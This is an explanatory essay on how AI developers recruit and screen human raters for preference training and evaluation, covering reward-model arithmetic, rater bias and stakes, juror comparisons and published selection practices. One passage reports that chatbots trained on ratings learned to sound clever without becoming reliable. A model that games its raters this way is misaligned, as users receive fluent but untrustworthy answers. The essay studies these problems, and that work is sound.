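# Screening human raters for expertise and bias in AI feedback and evaluation

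## What do human raters do for an AI system, and what counts as bias in one?

Human raters judge a model's outputs to help developers train or evaluate an AI system. Research papers often call them annotators or labelers. Most now work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and its developer then trains it further to make its answers useful and safe. Screening is any procedure for deciding, before or during the work, who may rate or who has to stop. It is difficult because the people who know most about a question often have a reason to want a particular answer.

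Raters do three jobs. In a preference comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the developer trains on the choice. In an evaluation, raters grade answers so that the developer or an outsider can learn how capable or dangerous a model is. In red teaming, raters search for harmful or faulty behaviour, usually by trying to provoke it. Anthropic lists all three jobs in its system card (a developer's published test report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which says that workers from outside platforms contribute "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

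These jobs differ in how far others can check the work. A red-teamer succeeds by finding one real failure, which colleagues can reproduce whatever her motives were. They can't reproduce a preference in the same way, and a single choice between two answers means little until it is combined with thousands of others. Grading falls between the two, and it matters who grades whose work. The same card describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, paired with language-model specialists, had 16 hours to devise new ways of building resistance to engineered pathogens. Independent experts then graded the results.

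### From a choice to a trained model

The training path starts when the model writes two answers to a request and a rater picks one. It starts this way because, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this mark to a choice between the two answers before training. The choice is relative, so a rater may pick a wrong answer because the other is worse.

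The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that learns from the recorded choices to give any answer a score. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for contests between pairs. If each answer has a hidden strength p, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

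Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Fitting adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

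In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People never read most of these answers. Any pattern the raters' choices share, including a mistake, can reach the finished model through the scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices, but the raters' task is the same.

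Models now do much of the rating. A developer can ask one model which of two answers better fits a written list of principles, then train another on the verdicts. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. He reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, human feedback "continues to play a central role" in this later stage of training. In an experiment described in *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents did the training themselves, but they worked from people's votes on answers in 213 to 276 contests per agent, and people also judged the final models. Humans also decide the correct answers in many benchmarks and handle the hard cases that models get wrong. Some write rubrics, which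 are lists of criteria that models use to score answers. Bias in a rubric has more influence than bias in a single preference, because it recurs every time a model applies the rubric, while the preference is only one of many.

### Expertise, stake, bias and random error

Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who reads medical scans, compares two answers to the question "May a hospital let software read routine chest X-rays without a doctor checking the results?" Answer A allows this for some plainly normal scans, under listed conditions. Answer B requires a radiologist to check every scan.

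The doctor's expertise is the knowledge or skill that makes her judgment on this subject more accurate. She knows which abnormalities are easy to miss, and she can see when an answer misdescribes a clinical study. A stake is a prior interest, loyalty or conviction that gives a person a reason to want one answer. She has one because the software may take away part of her work. A colleague who owns shares in the company that sells it has an opposing stake, and a third doctor may have no financial stake but a firm belief that a machine should never decide alone.

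Stakes of this kind are common in the current market for expert raters. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their own jobs to AI. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) profiles one such worker under the pseudonym Katya. She blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her work in content marketing. The recruiting company Mercor then hired her to write ideal chatbot answers and the criteria for judging them. The prospect depressed her, but she liked the work and needed the money. Such a stake gives a rater a motive for bias, but it is hard to say which way it would tilt her ratings, or how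 far, if at all.

Bias is a systematic error in a person's judgments. The radiologist is biased if, over hundreds of such pairs, she favours answers that keep radiologists in work more often than the evidence warrants. Random errors, such as misreading a sentence at the end of a long shift or clicking the wrong box, have no consistent direction, so their effect shrinks when the developer averages many independent judgments. A person with a stake can be unbiased, either because she corrects for it or because it has no bearing on the question at hand. Raters can also be biased without a stake, for example if they prefer long answers despite gaining nothing from them. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data, and *RSI Arena* gives its models' ratings both with and without a correction for style.

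Bias can do more damage to a reward model than the same amount of random error. If well-informed raters with no stake would choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, the reward model's formula gives A a lead of about 0.41 points. If a fifth of the judgments are coin flips, A still wins 58% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5), and its lead shrinks to 0.32 points. If that fifth comes instead from people who always choose B, A wins only 48%, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Ten times as much data from the same pool would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

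Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI judges has low noise and high bias. That seems reasonable for a large, mixed crowd whose biases partly cancel, but it is less safe to assume for a small panel from one profession, whose members may all lean the same way. A developer cannot detect such a shared bias by checking whether raters agree, because people who share a stake will tend to agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, cites a review in which most of the major papers on training from human feedback did not even report agreement statistics in their methods sections.

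Disagreement between raters is no easier to interpret. In Anthropic's tests of whether Mythos 5.1 could help someone make chemical weapons, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a score of 0. The third expert may have been biased, had a bad session, or understood the chemistry better than the other two. With so few scores, nobody can tell which from the numbers alone.

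### Why compare raters with jurors?

Courts have long had to decide who is fit to judge. In a jury trial, lay citizens settle the disputed facts, and in some countries, above all the United States, lawyers help choose the jurors. Voir dire is the questioning of prospective jurors before the trial to identify those who cannot be impartial. A lawyer who hears a reason to doubt a prospective juror's impartiality can raise a challenge for cause, and a judge who accepts the reason removes that person. A peremptory strike lets one side remove a prospective juror without giving a reason. Scientific jury selection uses surveys and statistics to predict which jurors will favour one side.

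Each device has a near equivalent for raters. A developer can ask applicants about their interests, exclude those who declare a conflict, drop people without giving a reason, or recruit by demographic profile. Researchers have studied the courtroom versions for decades, both in real trials and with mock jurors (research participants who decide a simulated case), and their findings are evidence on whether screening for bias works.

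Raters differ from jurors in two ways that limit the comparison. A court can dismiss a juror who happens to know the subject because witnesses supply the specialist knowledge, but a developer often hires raters for that knowledge. A juror also typically delivers only one verdict, while a rater makes hundreds of judgments, in which a statistician may be able to detect a bias that no interview would have revealed.

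### Coyne's three roles

Bias, on the definition above, is a tilt away from what a judgment should track. Calling a rater biased therefore requires first saying what she was supposed to track, which developers seldom do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Each role implies a different answer to who is qualified and a different view of the radiologist's stake.

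A rater who extends the designers' judgment does what they would do if they had time to read every answer. She qualifies if she can reproduce their verdicts, and they may overrule her when they think she got one wrong. A personal stake matters only if it makes her verdicts differ from theirs, and that difference is the reason to remove her, whatever caused it. A stake that matches the designers' own would go undetected, but it would do no harm in this role. Screening raters cannot show whether the designers themselves are biased.

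In the evidence role, a rater's judgment gives the designers a reason to change their minds. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as how often the software misses a collapsed lung, a qualified rater is one with relevant knowledge, and a stake is a potential fault because it can make her report less accurate. Coyne refers here to Condorcet's jury theorem. In the theorem's classic form, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member is more likely right than wrong and that they judge independently. A shared stake breaks that independence, so twenty radiologists who fear for the same jobs provide less evidence than twenty who judge independently.

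The developer may instead need evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether patients would accept a scan that no doctor had read. A representative sample can provide this, as in an opinion poll, and its members need no special knowledge. Their interests and convictions are part of what the developer is measuring, so removing everyone who cares about the answer would spoil the poll. Filling it with radiologists would also spoil it, because they would be overrepresented, even if nothing was wrong with any individual reply. Coyne also allows developers to ask people who are good at detecting a community's views. A stake in the answer can bias these people, since a radiologist who has to guess what most patients want may report what she wants herself.

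The third and least familiar role is that of a rater with authority, who gives the designers a reason to act because of who she is, whether or not she is right. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". He argues that this authority requires random or representative selection from the public and, in all likelihood, the designers' agreement to be bound by the outcome, so no single rater acquires it just by taking the job. Ordinary stakes are part of what such a group represents, and a panel that excluded everyone with an interest could no longer claim to speak for anyone. The comparison also suggests a limit on which interests are acceptable. Many legislatures let members vote on taxes they will pay themselves but forbid them to take money for a vote. By the same reasoning, a radiologist could sit on a representative panel about medical AI, but someone paid by the software company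 should not.

Coyne argues that the right role for raters depends on what standard determines the answer to a question. The correct dose of a drug does not depend on anyone's opinion, so he would use raters as a source of evidence about the facts. Whether repeating certain words from popular songs is offensive depends on community standards, while an assistant's tone of voice is largely up to its designers. He recommends the authority role for politically contested matters, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Although the election had a winner, the choice to decline raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

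### What happens when the roles mix

Coyne mainly warns that a pipeline, the whole process from recruiting raters to training on their choices, can defeat its own purpose when its stages are designed around different roles for the raters. In one of his cases, a developer wants to learn community standards but removes the raters who disagree with its designers.

The same thing could happen on a matter of fact, as an example with invented numbers shows. Engineers write a ten-question entrance test about AI in radiology, but three of the answers in their key are wrong. A radiologist answers all ten questions correctly, so she matches the key on only seven. If passing requires 75% agreement, she fails, while an applicant who shares all the engineers' misconceptions gets full marks. OpenAI applied a soft version of that 75% threshold when it chose raters for its InstructGPT model, as Coyne recounts,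 but it said openly that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and the rule was coherent for that purpose. The rule is a problem when the developer wants expert evidence, though even then it doesn't always exclude the expert. If the engineers had got only two answers wrong, the radiologist would have scored 80% and passed. This fits Coyne's fairly modest claim that conflicting features undermine a goal without wholly negating it.

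The conflict can also enter when a developer adds up the votes. Suppose 70 of 100 representative raters choose answer A and 30 choose B because they find A offensive. A reward model fitted to all 100 choices gives A a lead of about 0.85 points, and anyone can calculate the split from that lead. If the developer first reduces the votes to a majority verdict, the training data shows only that A won. That may be a sensible way to remove random error when a question has one correct answer, but when the question is about what a community thinks, it discards the split, which is the finding. Keeping the split in the reward model does not fully protect the 30, because further training still pushes towards the answer with the higher score.

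Vague instructions produce a failure that Coyne calls fragmentation. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and he points out that a rater could read this as referring to company policy, her own understanding of the words, or the community's. A radiologist and an engineer who read the instruction differently will disagree, and their disagreement will look like bias or random error even though each has answered a different question well. Katya's case was more extreme. According to 凤凰网, nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, which must have made it harder to guess what the designers would want. Coyne suggests that unclear roles may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by giving similar groups of raters instructions written for different roles and comparing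 the results. Coyne asks for empirical work of roughly this sort.

He calls a further failure misattribution, which occurs when a developer's public account of its raters does not match what it does with them. A company may select raters who agree with its staff, then say that it deferred to independent experts or to a representative public. Responsibility for a harmful answer then seems to pass to the raters, although the company kept control. Screening makes this easy because outsiders see the panel but not the people the company rejected.

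Coyne thinks evidence and authority can go together. In an example he borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random. He thinks extension and evidence usually conflict because they aim at different targets, except where the designers themselves want to track the facts. That exception may apply widely. Most developers would presumably say that on medical questions they want the truth rather than their own opinion, in which case they should choose raters for knowledge and stop marking them against an in-house answer key.

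Coyne is strictest about mixing authority and extension, which he calls "flatly inconsistent". This looks too strong if it means that designers may not instruct a representative panel at all. Judges instruct jurors on the law, and the jury still has authority over the verdict. Coyne partly concedes this when he says that designers may choose the values and the method of counting, as long as they do not interfere after that. The conflict begins when designers pick panel members for agreement or overrule them afterwards.

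The claim that mixing can defeat a purpose is therefore logically sound, and the arithmetic above shows that the conditions for it are not unusual. How often mixing harms a real model is unknown. Coyne argues from published descriptions of training methods and reports no experiment of his own. He proposes splitting a rating task into separate dimensions and assigning each the rater role that suits it. The question about unsupervised X-ray software splits naturally into three parts. People who can read scans and studies should judge its miss rate, and a sample of patients should judge whether patients would accept it. A representative panel or the company might decide whether an assistant should take a side in the dispute at all. The same radiologist could serve in a different role in each part, and her stake would need attention mainly in the first. Separate pipelines cost more, and someone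 still has to decide how much weight each one gets. Coyne acknowledges this and adds that any single pipeline includes the same weighting implicitly.

### What affected people know

A person's stake in a decision often has the same source as her knowledge about it, so the stake is not merely a hazard. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, a school of thought associated with the philosopher Sandra Harding, which holds that a person's social position affects what she can know. He applies this to harm, arguing that often only people in the relevant position can anticipate how a decision will hurt them.

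The argument is roughly that some harms become visible only to people who live with a system every day. Outsiders lack that experience and may not know what to ask, so a panel without the affected people will miss some harms, however intelligent and fair its members are. A radiologist who has to sign reports drafted by software may notice that she checks them less carefully as the day goes on. A patient whose tumour a program missed knows what it took to get a person to look again. Both have an obvious stake, so a screening rule that removes everyone with a stake also removes them and what they know.

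An opinion poll needs a panel that matches the population's proportions, but Coyne argues that diversity matters more when the aim is to find as many kinds of harm as possible. A group that makes up one in 200 people might have no member on a representative panel of 50, yet be the only group to encounter a particular failure.

The strong form of the argument, that only the affected can know, is hard to defend, because outsiders can learn a great deal by listening, and affected people disagree among themselves. Coyne's weaker version, which says "often", is easier to defend. Noticing a harm is also different from measuring it. The patient can establish that software missed a tumour. She cannot tell from this whether it misses more tumours than tired doctors do, though the experience strongly inclines her to think so. Her knowledge is therefore most useful where she can point to something that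 others can check, as in red-teaming. Her stake does the most damage when the developer has only her score to go on.

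## How do AI developers choose their raters today?

Developers mainly choose raters who agree with the developers' own staff, write well or, increasingly, hold professional credentials. None of the published procedures discussed here includes a question about what an applicant stands to gain or lose from an answer. The most detailed descriptions date from 2022 and 2023, when a few companies still published their entrance tests.

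### The early entrance tests

OpenAI needed raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, who could recognise and handle offensive or upsetting material. It found applicants through the freelance marketplace Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers labelled a set of texts for sensitivity and measured how often each applicant gave the same labels. They also compared applicants' rankings of model answers with their own. Applicants then wrote replies to some delicate requests, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7. Applicants also named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

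The researchers used anonymised results to choose people who did well on all of this. The threshold for agreement was 75% and the one for writing was 6 out of 7, though both were soft. The researchers wanted a team that could recognise insults against many kinds of people, but for legal reasons they could not hire on demographic criteria. Instead, they used the question about cultural groups, which relied on applicants' assessments of their own abilities. Such a question probably selects for confidence as well as knowledge.

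Of the 19 raters who later answered a survey about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a degree, though none had a doctorate. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each. OpenAI had found educated generalists who could write tactfully and saw sensitive material much as its researchers did. OpenAI could not tell from its tests whether they knew any medicine or law, or had a reason to favour one answer.

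The tests did not obviously make raters more consistent with each other either. The screened raters, who produced the training data, agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the tests, agreed 77.3% of the time. The gap is small and may be unrelated to the screening.

Anthropic took almost the opposite approach that year. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with a model would also judge its answers well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how they invited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They did not filter on agreement, and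 they largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They later found that workers and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, which they called poor. Chance agreement would be 50%, so 63% is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter screening, but 20 people is a small crowd. If they supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average, so one person's habits can affect the reward model. Good writing is also weak evidence of good fact-checking. The researchers had not expected workers to check much, and they noticed that workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A strong conviction would not have made a fluent writer less likely to pass the screening.

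Meta set the strictest tests of the three companies when it chose raters for its Llama 2 model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), applicants first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and needed 90% on the opening part to continue. The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, and included two writing exercises. To pass, applicants had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third test, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26. Finally, they wrote replies to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff marked the replies by hand.

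These tests select for literacy, stamina and a close match with company policy. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) doubts whether the tests applied to the people who made preference comparisons, as opposed to those who wrote model answers for training. Meta's description refers to "different data collection tasks", which suggests that the tests applied to both groups.

### What agreement with staff can show

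Agreement soon became a standard criterion. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers picking "super raters" for their high agreement with the research team. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two common screens, agreement among raters and agreement between raters and experts. These tests catch people who click at random or misunderstand the instructions. They also suit a developer that wants raters to extend its own judgment, the first of the roles Coyne distinguishes.

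Meta's 31-question test shows how selective screening tests can be. Applicants must agree with the team on at least 27 questions (87%) to pass. If each question is an independent trial, an applicant who would agree with the team on 90% of such questions in the long run has about an 81% chance of passing, compared with only 23% for one who would agree on 80%.

An applicant can therefore disagree with the team on at most four questions and still pass. Suppose that five of the 31 questions depend on a belief that the team shares, such as how freely a chatbot may criticise a religion. Anyone who consistently holds the opposite view will fail, even if they answer the other 26 perfectly. Someone who misreads five questions gets the same score, so the team can't tell from the score alone whether an applicant disagreed or was careless. The people who pass will agree with one another on that subject.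 If the team was biased, the pool of raters will share its bias and exclude the people most likely to object.

Uniformity also limits what a developer gains by hiring more people. Suppose that all raters make errors of about the same size, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. An average over n of them is then only as accurate as an average over

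n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With ρ = 0.2, forty raters are worth about 4.5 independent ones, and no pool of that kind, however large, is worth more than five. Selecting people who match one answer key is likely to increase ρ, because it favours those who make the same mistakes as the authors of the key. It may also reduce each person's random error, so the developer can still come out ahead, but high agreement in the selected pool does not show which effect is larger.

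A financial stake is even harder to detect with these tests. An applicant who owns shares in a drug company can match the answer key on politeness, grammar and sensitive speech, because the shares will matter only when a question is about drugs. Applicants can also pass by guessing what the AI developer wants, without agreeing with it.

### From crowdworkers to professionals

Entrance tests for generalists became less useful as models improved. Around 2025, according to 凤凰网, people in the industry worried that progress was about to level off, because chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs, but there is no equivalent check for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers responded by spending billions of dollars to have professionals write detailed criteria for good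 work in their fields.

Mercor, the company that hired the former content marketer Katya, grew out of this demand. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers abroad, but changed course when AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce training data. Mercor reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. In November 2026, its chief executive, Foody, announced new funding that valued the company at $20 billion, double the previous year's figure (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). He writes that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it", which is also his pitch for Mercor's services. PYMNTS reports that platforms of this kind place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered copywriters $45 an hour and up, about a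 ninth of the top rate for attorneys.

Her experience suggests how such a company vets people. She turned on her camera, and an AI interviewer asked her specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. When that project ended abruptly, the company offered her another, grading conversations between a chatbot and its users. The onboarding call was 45 minutes after she was due to sign, which left little time for any screening specific to the new task.

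A live interview makes it harder for applicants to claim someone else's qualifications, and a background check can help confirm their identity, but neither measures how accurate their ratings will be. Katya's account also covers only one person's experience of writing and grading work, and Mercor may well check a surgeon's licence more thoroughly than a copywriter's résumé.

Monitoring software could also help with a newer problem: raters can ask a chatbot for the answer. A rater who does this passes on the chatbot's bias as human judgment, and if many raters consult the same chatbot, their errors become correlated. Software that records what is open on a work computer might catch some of this, but it would miss a question typed into a phone. Developers have published little about how they enforce rules on AI use, so it is hard to tell how much of the expert feedback they buy is the experts'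 own.

The evaluation project behind *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which tested Russian-speaking language models, published clearer criteria for choosing graders than most companies do. Its expert graders needed a relevant education, practical experience in their field and some familiarity with language models. Practical experience could mean substantial legal practice for a lawyer, or publications and laboratory work for a scientist. Panels of experts then collected obviously good, obviously bad and doubtful texts to show graders how to apply each grading criterion, with short instructions on how to reason about the doubtful ones.

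Those criteria test for knowledge much more directly than Meta's did. They could still bias the panel, because graders had to be users of language models already and, ideally, to have helped prepare training data for one. Such people will understand the task quickly but may also think better of AI than colleagues who avoid it. A lawyer who refuses to use chatbots on principle would not qualify, even if she were good at spotting bad legal answers.

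### What companies disclose, and whether they ask about conflicts

Outsiders now know less about raters than they did in 2022. Chalkidis examined the public documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, covering about three years up to August 2025. He graded how much information each set of documents gave on ten questions, from 0 (none) to 4 (complete). One question was how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters.

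Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had given high-quality information about their methods, and only in early projects. Chalkidis found nothing further about rater selection in OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards, or in Meta's after Llama 2. The documents for Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models did not cover it. For Gemini, Google said it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data and evaluation projects, but did not make clear whether these included preference comparisons. In its cards for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers. An outsider who wants to know how the company's raters were chosen may therefore need to see the platforms' rules as well as Anthropic's.

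Chalkidis allows that trade secrecy may explain some of the silence, but he gives more weight to three other causes: companies now write mostly about new capabilities, they may have changed little in how they collect human feedback, and they rely more on feedback from models. He also objects that the silence hides the people who do the work, which he calls "labor obfuscation". Whatever the reason, a company can call its raters experts without telling people who want to judge the panel how many raters there were, what they knew or who had paid them before.

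None of the surveyed selection procedures mentions conflicts of interest. The three criteria in *Eye of Judgement* do not cover them, and Katya's account of joining Mercor includes no question about them. A background check may reveal a former employer, but it does not replace asking whether a rater owns shares in an affected company, sells a competing product or campaigns on the issue. This evidence covers only published practice. Companies and platforms may ask privately, but if they do, they have not said so where readers of their test results could see it.

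Secrecy about clients makes it harder for raters to declare conflicts of interest. Katya did not know whose model she was training, so she could not have declared an interest in the company that made it. Secrecy does stop raters from favouring a company out of loyalty, since they don't know it is involved. But it doesn't address a rater's stake in the subject itself, because a professional who is teaching a model to do her own job can see that from the task.

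Mercor's growth creates another possible conflict. Besides working for AI developers, the company now evaluates AI agents for ordinary businesses, and Foody writes that both kinds of client draw on "the same expert network". An expert could help train a model and later grade it for a business deciding whether to use it. Mercor could prevent this by checking its own assignment records, without asking the expert.

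### Removing raters after they have started

A developer can also screen people by the ratings they give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied how leaving out inconsistent raters affects judgments of harm. They argue that people often give ratings without a settled opinion, and that developers then train on those ratings as if they were preferences. In one set of chatbot conversations, a single rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

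Their filtering test used ratings from another project, *PluriHarms*. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people online and had each of them rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful). They chose mostly borderline requests to study disagreement, and told the raters to use their own values.

Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed an indirect measure of inconsistency. They had three language models assign the requests to harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater with at least five requests in a theme, they calculated

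inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings of the same size.

A value near 0 means the rater scores everything in the theme alike. A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across a random selection of requests. The researchers split the raters at the median value, then repeatedly drew five raters for each request from each of three groups: the full pool, the more consistent half and the less consistent half. The majority of each five decided whether the request was harmful, with a score of 50 as the dividing line.

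One study reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points, but its appendix supports smaller figures. Using only the consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%. Using only the inconsistent half changed 11, and the published percentage appears to be the sum of the two (28 of 150). The 13.19 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings. Because the halves are equal in size, the full pool's average lies midway between theirs, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points. Some of the flips may also be due to chance, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would help estimate how many.

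Even the smaller figures are large for a step that might seem like routine data cleaning. The filter also shifts the ratings toward greater harm, because the more consistent raters judged the requests to be more harmful. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. It is therefore unclear whether the filter removes random error or people with a more permissive view.

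The ratings certainly contained random error. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. But the filter selected people by the spread of their ratings within a theme, not by their ratings of these pairs, and requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen requests that ranged from benign to plainly dangerous.

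Five requests about self-harm might range from a question about research statistics to a demand for instructions. A rater who gives all five a 90 has an inconsistency of 0. Another rater gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If those scores are about as widely spread as her ratings overall, her inconsistency is close to 1, even if she has put the requests in the right order. The filter would keep the first rater, who reacted only to the topic, and might remove the second, who paid attention to what each request asked for. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, since anyone who marks every request on an alarming subject as harmful will look both strict and consistent.

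The people removed do not seem to belong to a particular demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm scores and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones, but traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation. So the filter excludes a disproportionate number of people who see less harm in borderline requests, though it probably does not exclude people for being liberal, for example. A developer who wants to know what a community considers acceptable would therefore be discarding some of the relevant views.

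Repeating identical items would separate the two explanations better, because a rater who gives the same text very different scores is inconsistent whether her views are strict or permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5 to 8% of a rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. A rater with a firm stake would still pass, because she can give the same biased answer both times. The researchers acknowledge that consistency does not establish validity, and they leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

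## How much does domain expertise improve a rating?

To test whether expertise makes ratings more accurate, researchers need experts and laypeople to judge the same outputs, ideally with a known answer to check both against. Comparisons so far suggest that expertise matters a great deal for factual and technical judgments and much less for taste. Few of them measure accuracy directly, because researchers usually grade the other raters against the experts' answers.

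Expertise could help a radiologist, for example, spot a false statement about a scan, know which omissions would matter to a patient, and distrust an answer that reads well but is wrong.

### Catching factual errors

Experts and online crowdworkers can give the same text unrelated scores. According to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), Fabbri and colleagues had both groups score the same computer-generated summaries in 2021 and found a correlation close to zero between their average scores. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because the crowdworkers at first agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 against 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experts reached 0.71 in a second round. Fabbri and colleagues also noticed a halo effect among the crowdworkers, who tended to give a summary similar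 scores on every criterion even when it was better on some than on others.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd and AI ratings with experts' ratings on separate criteria. On consistency, meaning whether the source text supports the summary, the crowd's median rating had an alpha of −0.35 with the experts' ratings, which is worse than chance. Google's Gemma 3 model reached 0.65. Part of this gap may come from how people used the scale, since alpha also falls when a group ranks the summaries as the experts do but scores them all lower. Differences in scale use could also help explain why the crowd and two AI judges all agreed with the experts less than chance would predict on fluency. The AI judges gave much lower fluency scores than the experts did, yet the researchers could recover the experts' ratings fairly well from the models'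 internal activity.

Expertise made a less dramatic difference in ratings of medical answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each checked 70 answers about medication from physicians and 70 from ChatGPT. The beginner reported factual errors in 32 of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39, so detections did not rise steadily with training. The expert also faulted 12 of the physicians' answers, while the others faulted 4 and 5. Because there was only one evaluator at each level, these differences may reflect personal strictness as much as knowledge. Nobody independently confirmed that the additional errors the expert reported were real.

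### Resisting fluent answers

Laypeople often fail to notice when a well-written answer is unreliable. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed about 300 people medical answers from doctors and from an older language model. Four physicians had already rated the model's answers for accuracy. Participants found the model's low-accuracy answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers and about as valid and trustworthy, and they were about as willing to follow them.

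However, the "low accuracy" category included any answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. And because the physicians' ratings defined accuracy, the experiment cannot show how often a physician would have been fooled by an inaccurate answer. The model's style also influenced experts, who rated its answers more highly when they did not know their source. In a later study of chatbot advice, *But it sounded confident*, users were sceptical of inaccurate answers in some scenarios and largely accepted them in others.

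This weakness can also distort tests of AI judges. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared an AI judge with lay users and subject experts in dietetics and mental health. Lay users agreed with the judge 80% of the time in both fields, significantly more often than the experts did. A developer who validated the judge against lay raters alone would therefore overestimate how often experts agree with it.

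### Knowing what matters

Some judgments require knowledge of a whole field as well as the facts in front of the rater. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, give the example of a research proposal that calls its method the best available. A reviewer who does not know the method has to take this claim on trust. One who knows the method but not the field can judge whether it would work, but not whether rival groups have something better. Similarly, a rater needs to know the field to notice that a model's answer, though accurate in every sentence, recommends a treatment that doctors have stopped using.

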